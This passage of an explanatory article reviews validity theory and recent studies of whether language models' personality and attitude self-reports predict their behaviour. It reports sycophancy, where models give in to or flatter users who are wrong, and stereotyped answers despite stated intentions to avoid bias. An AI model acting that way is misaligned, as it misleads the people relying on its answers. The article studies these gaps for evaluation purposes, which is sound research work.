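Four years after his paper on alpha, Lee Cronbach published *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* with Paul Meehl (1955). They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking them.

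In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The test's 0.45 correlation with peers' ratings of the students' tenseness supports the anxiety interpretation, and its negligible correlations with career aims and social class make ambition unlikely.

Internal consistency plays a small part in this process. Item correlations support validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that "High internal consistency may lower validity." They also describe response bias on a reasoning test, where scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item said.

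A test's correlation with something it should not measure can put a limit on its validity. If a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. Plisiecki and colleagues found a distress dimension across 50 models that correlated at 0.89 with a general tendency to agree. By the same reasoning, if that tendency has nothing to do with distress, at least 79% of the dimension's variance would be irrelevant, leaving at most 21% for distress. That assumption is doubtful for models that deny all inner states.

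Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlations with other variables may be evidence of validity, but they do not constitute it.

A third approach starts from the intended use of the scores. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as assessing an argument. The researcher sets out every inference and assumption between the observed answers and the final conclusion or decision. Kane considers an interpretation or use valid if the researcher has stated it clearly and supported it with appropriate evidence. One doubtful inference can therefore make a scale invalid for one purpose but leave it valid for another.

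The three theories lead to different conclusions about a language model with an alpha of 0.95 on an agreeableness scale. Suppose the scale is balanced and alpha was computed across 500 personas. Suppose also that the model describes itself as agreeable when it has no persona, but its self-ratings have repeatedly failed to predict whether it gives in to users who are wrong.

In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the alpha confirms one prediction of a theory of agreeableness, that the scale's items correlate, but only for the roles. The failed predictions count against the claim that the scale measures the model's agreeableness. They write that nobody can maintain such a claim "in the face of recurrent negative results". The researcher could revise the theory, for example by proposing that agreeableness in models affects their tone and not whether they give in, but would then have to test that prediction.

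Under the causal definition, neither the alpha nor the failed predictions show whether the scale is valid. If some internal state of the model amounts to agreeableness and causes its answers, the scale is valid even if other training stops that state from influencing what the model does when a user is wrong. Accurate predictions wouldn't establish validity either, because a persona text could cause both the answers and the behaviour. To establish it, the researcher needs to change the state itself and find that the answers change too. Giving the model a persona does change its answers, but perhaps only because the persona text indicates which answers to give.

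Under Kane's approach, validity can be judged only for a stated use. A company might want to check whether a new system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, makes its character describe itself more warmly. The argument for that use is short, and the alpha supports one step in it, summarising the items as one score. If the company instead wants to choose a model that won't flatter its users, the argument also needs an inference from self-ratings to behaviour, which fails in this example.

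The disagreement between the first two theories is partly about what to call "agreeableness". A state that affects only questionnaire answers would be an odd kind of agreeableness, and Cronbach and Meehl require every psychological construct to be relevant to behaviour. The disagreement hardly matters to most users of these scores, because they want to know what the model will do.

### Self-reports and behaviour

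Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires to 12 instruction-tuned models, all now superseded. They then tested the models on tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

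About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The largest Qwen model did best, with 82% of its associations in the predicted direction.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, using 27 runs that differed only in system prompt, temperature and random seed. The regressions therefore test whether a model behaves differently in runs where it describes itself differently. A stable trait would hardly vary between these runs, so it could predict almost nothing. Repeated runs give an alpha near 0 for the same reason. The regressions don't compare models, so more agreeable models could still be more sycophantic than less agreeable ones.

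The experiment with personas avoids this problem because the researchers deliberately changed the self-descriptions. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95), but its effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero (0.03).

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then tested related behaviour in ordinary tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and for racism they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users. Across models, questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. A possible reason is that openly offensive statements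 trigger safety training and a request for a reference letter does not.

The questionnaires correlated with each other as theory predicts. Across 17 models, sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47, and the other two expected correlations were 0.43 and −0.37. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant in a two-sided test, so all three are suggestive at best. Jung and colleagues left out alpha and factor analysis because nobody has established what a proper sample of language models would be. Their objection is sound, but it applies equally to these correlations.

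One defence of self-reports is that the Big Five are too broad for this kind of test. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, *The Personality Illusion*. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the exact behaviour in each task, such as flipping cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

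They gave the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The correlations are averages over the models:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three tasks, the best Big Five trait correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07 in the same conversation. Specific questions correlated much more strongly, averaging 0.40 on these tasks, which is within the human range. Including the implicit bias task lowers the average to 0.25. On that task, models gave more stereotyped answers in conditions where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues exclude it from the higher figure because theory predicts a negative correlation for that task.

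The comparison with people is less direct than it appears, because the human figure describes differences between people, while each correlation here comes from one model under 54 conditions. Those conditions included opposite versions of each questionnaire, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. The same carry-over can raise alpha when items share a conversation.

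The effect was clearest for sycophancy, where the models' self-reports in the two kinds of conversation correlated at 0.59 but their behaviour correlated at −0.02. Answering the questions had changed how the models behaved. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. Personas often made the self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any of the other nine models.

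### A questionnaire written for language models

Another defence of self-reports is that questionnaires written for humans cover the wrong behaviour, such as going to parties, which language models don't do. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026), Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers and refusing requests. Of these, 240 are statements to rate and 60 are scenarios with four possible responses. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

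Contreras chose five factors after comparing solutions with five to nine, although parallel analysis had suggested 19. The final questionnaire has 100 of the rated statements. Its factors are responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging), deference (staying within the request), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (original and confident opinions) and verbosity.

The strict CFA fitted badly, and even a looser model that let items load on several factors reached a CFI of only 0.646. Contreras therefore relied on replication, comparing loadings from runs 1 to 15 with those from runs 16 to 30, and found congruence coefficients of at least 0.957. But both halves contain the same 25 models, whose average answers hardly changed between halves, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. Leaving out one developer at a time was a better test. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original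 factors each time, but the verbosity factor's congruence fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests that gave models an opportunity to show each tendency. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models acted as judges of all 2,500. The human ratings contained noise, which lowers any correlation with them, so Contreras also reported a corrected value:

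corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of human ratings)

| Factor | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.974 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The average observed correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Because the self-reports were highly reliable, noise in them can't explain the low correlations. The human ratings weren't too noisy either, at least for guardedness, with a reliability of 0.62 and a correlation of 0.63 with the judges' ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

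With 25 models, a single correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant, so the study can rule out a moderate link on average but not for every factor. Verbosity may be a real exception, but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies. The verbosity and boldness scales also kept few reverse-keyed items, so response bias may have contributed to their high alphas.

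In the models' self-reports, their order on the rated statements was also unrelated to their order on scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. Part of the gap between self-report and behaviour may therefore come from the rating format, as Contreras acknowledges.

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings, so replacing the human raters with language models would have given a more favourable result. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), without a correction for testing several factors, but it is a reason not to validate one kind of language-model output solely against another.

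### Tests for AI or human tests in a fixed setup

In a position paper first circulated in 2025, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot is dead. They call it an "ontological error" to interpret a model's score as a human trait, because researchers developed both the items and the theory of the trait for people.

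They also object that many studies could hardly have produced a negative result. Average human scores on the Big Five range from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. A model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced scale scores exactly 3, which looks human. If a model's score is far from the human average, the researcher can say that the model has a different personality.

Sühr and colleagues want test development to start with regularities in the behaviour of AI systems. Researchers would define traits that describe these regularities, write items for a specified population of models, fit a measurement model and check its predictions. Contreras followed much of this procedure, but the instrument failed the check of its predictions. The result supports Sühr and colleagues' demand for validation, but it also shows that using traits made for AI instead of human ones is not enough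 to make self-reports predictive.

Serapio-García and colleagues take the opposing position that human scales are useful if researchers validate the scores again for a specific model and prompt setup. Human scales have tested items and a large body of theory about what the scores should correlate with. Kane's approach permits this use as long as the conclusions apply only to that setup. Researchers can use an agreeableness score to summarize how a prompted character describes itself without assuming that the model has human agreeableness.

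The evidence supports this position for a model's writing style, since the questionnaire scores in their study correlated with the personality ratings of posts written under the same prompts. It doesn't extend to choices such as whether to give in to a user, which the agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion* didn't change. Validation within one conversation also doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where the model hasn't answered a questionnaire first.

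Questionnaires appeal to researchers because they take less work than behavioural tests, but validating a questionnaire for a fixed setup requires those tests anyway. The questionnaire then saves work only if its predictions hold for models or setups that the researcher has not tested. Jung and colleagues recommend testing behaviour directly and using psychological theory to decide which behaviour to test. This is the safer choice for decisions about deployment.

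### What a study must report

Readers can interpret an alpha or a CFA from a language model only if the study reports the following:

- What a row is, and how many rows are independent. Reused biographies and repeated runs make a sample look larger than it is. Jung and colleagues also ask researchers to explain how their sample of models compares with a human sample.
- The full persona texts and the variance between personas. GPT-4's alphas were acceptable with invented characters but mostly too low with demographic profiles.
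- The temperature, the item order, and whether items shared a conversation. Carry-over between answers can raise alpha even when reliability is 0.
- The keying of every item, and the correlation between forward and reverse means before any flipping. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' traits against their behaviour, also warns that agreement with conflicting items can make alpha misleading. On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, response bias alone can produce a high alpha.
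- Results for several wordings and both option orders. When Jung and colleagues reversed the options on the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers. An alpha from a single wording conceals this.
- Every item and row that the researchers removed, and how they handled refusals. Otherwise readers can't tell that the results describe a shorter questionnaire.
- The complete factor model, including the estimation method, the signs of the loadings, the factor correlations and any failed estimations. Uncorrelated facets, as in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with people, can guarantee a poor fit.
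- Human answers to the same items, analysed with the same factor model and a similar number of rows. People's own answers often miss the usual cutoffs too.
- For any claim about what a model will do, its behaviour in separate conversations, with people rating at least some of it. Self-reported sycophancy predicted behaviour only when the questionnaire was still in the conversation, and the language-model judges agreed with self-reported responsiveness much more than people did.
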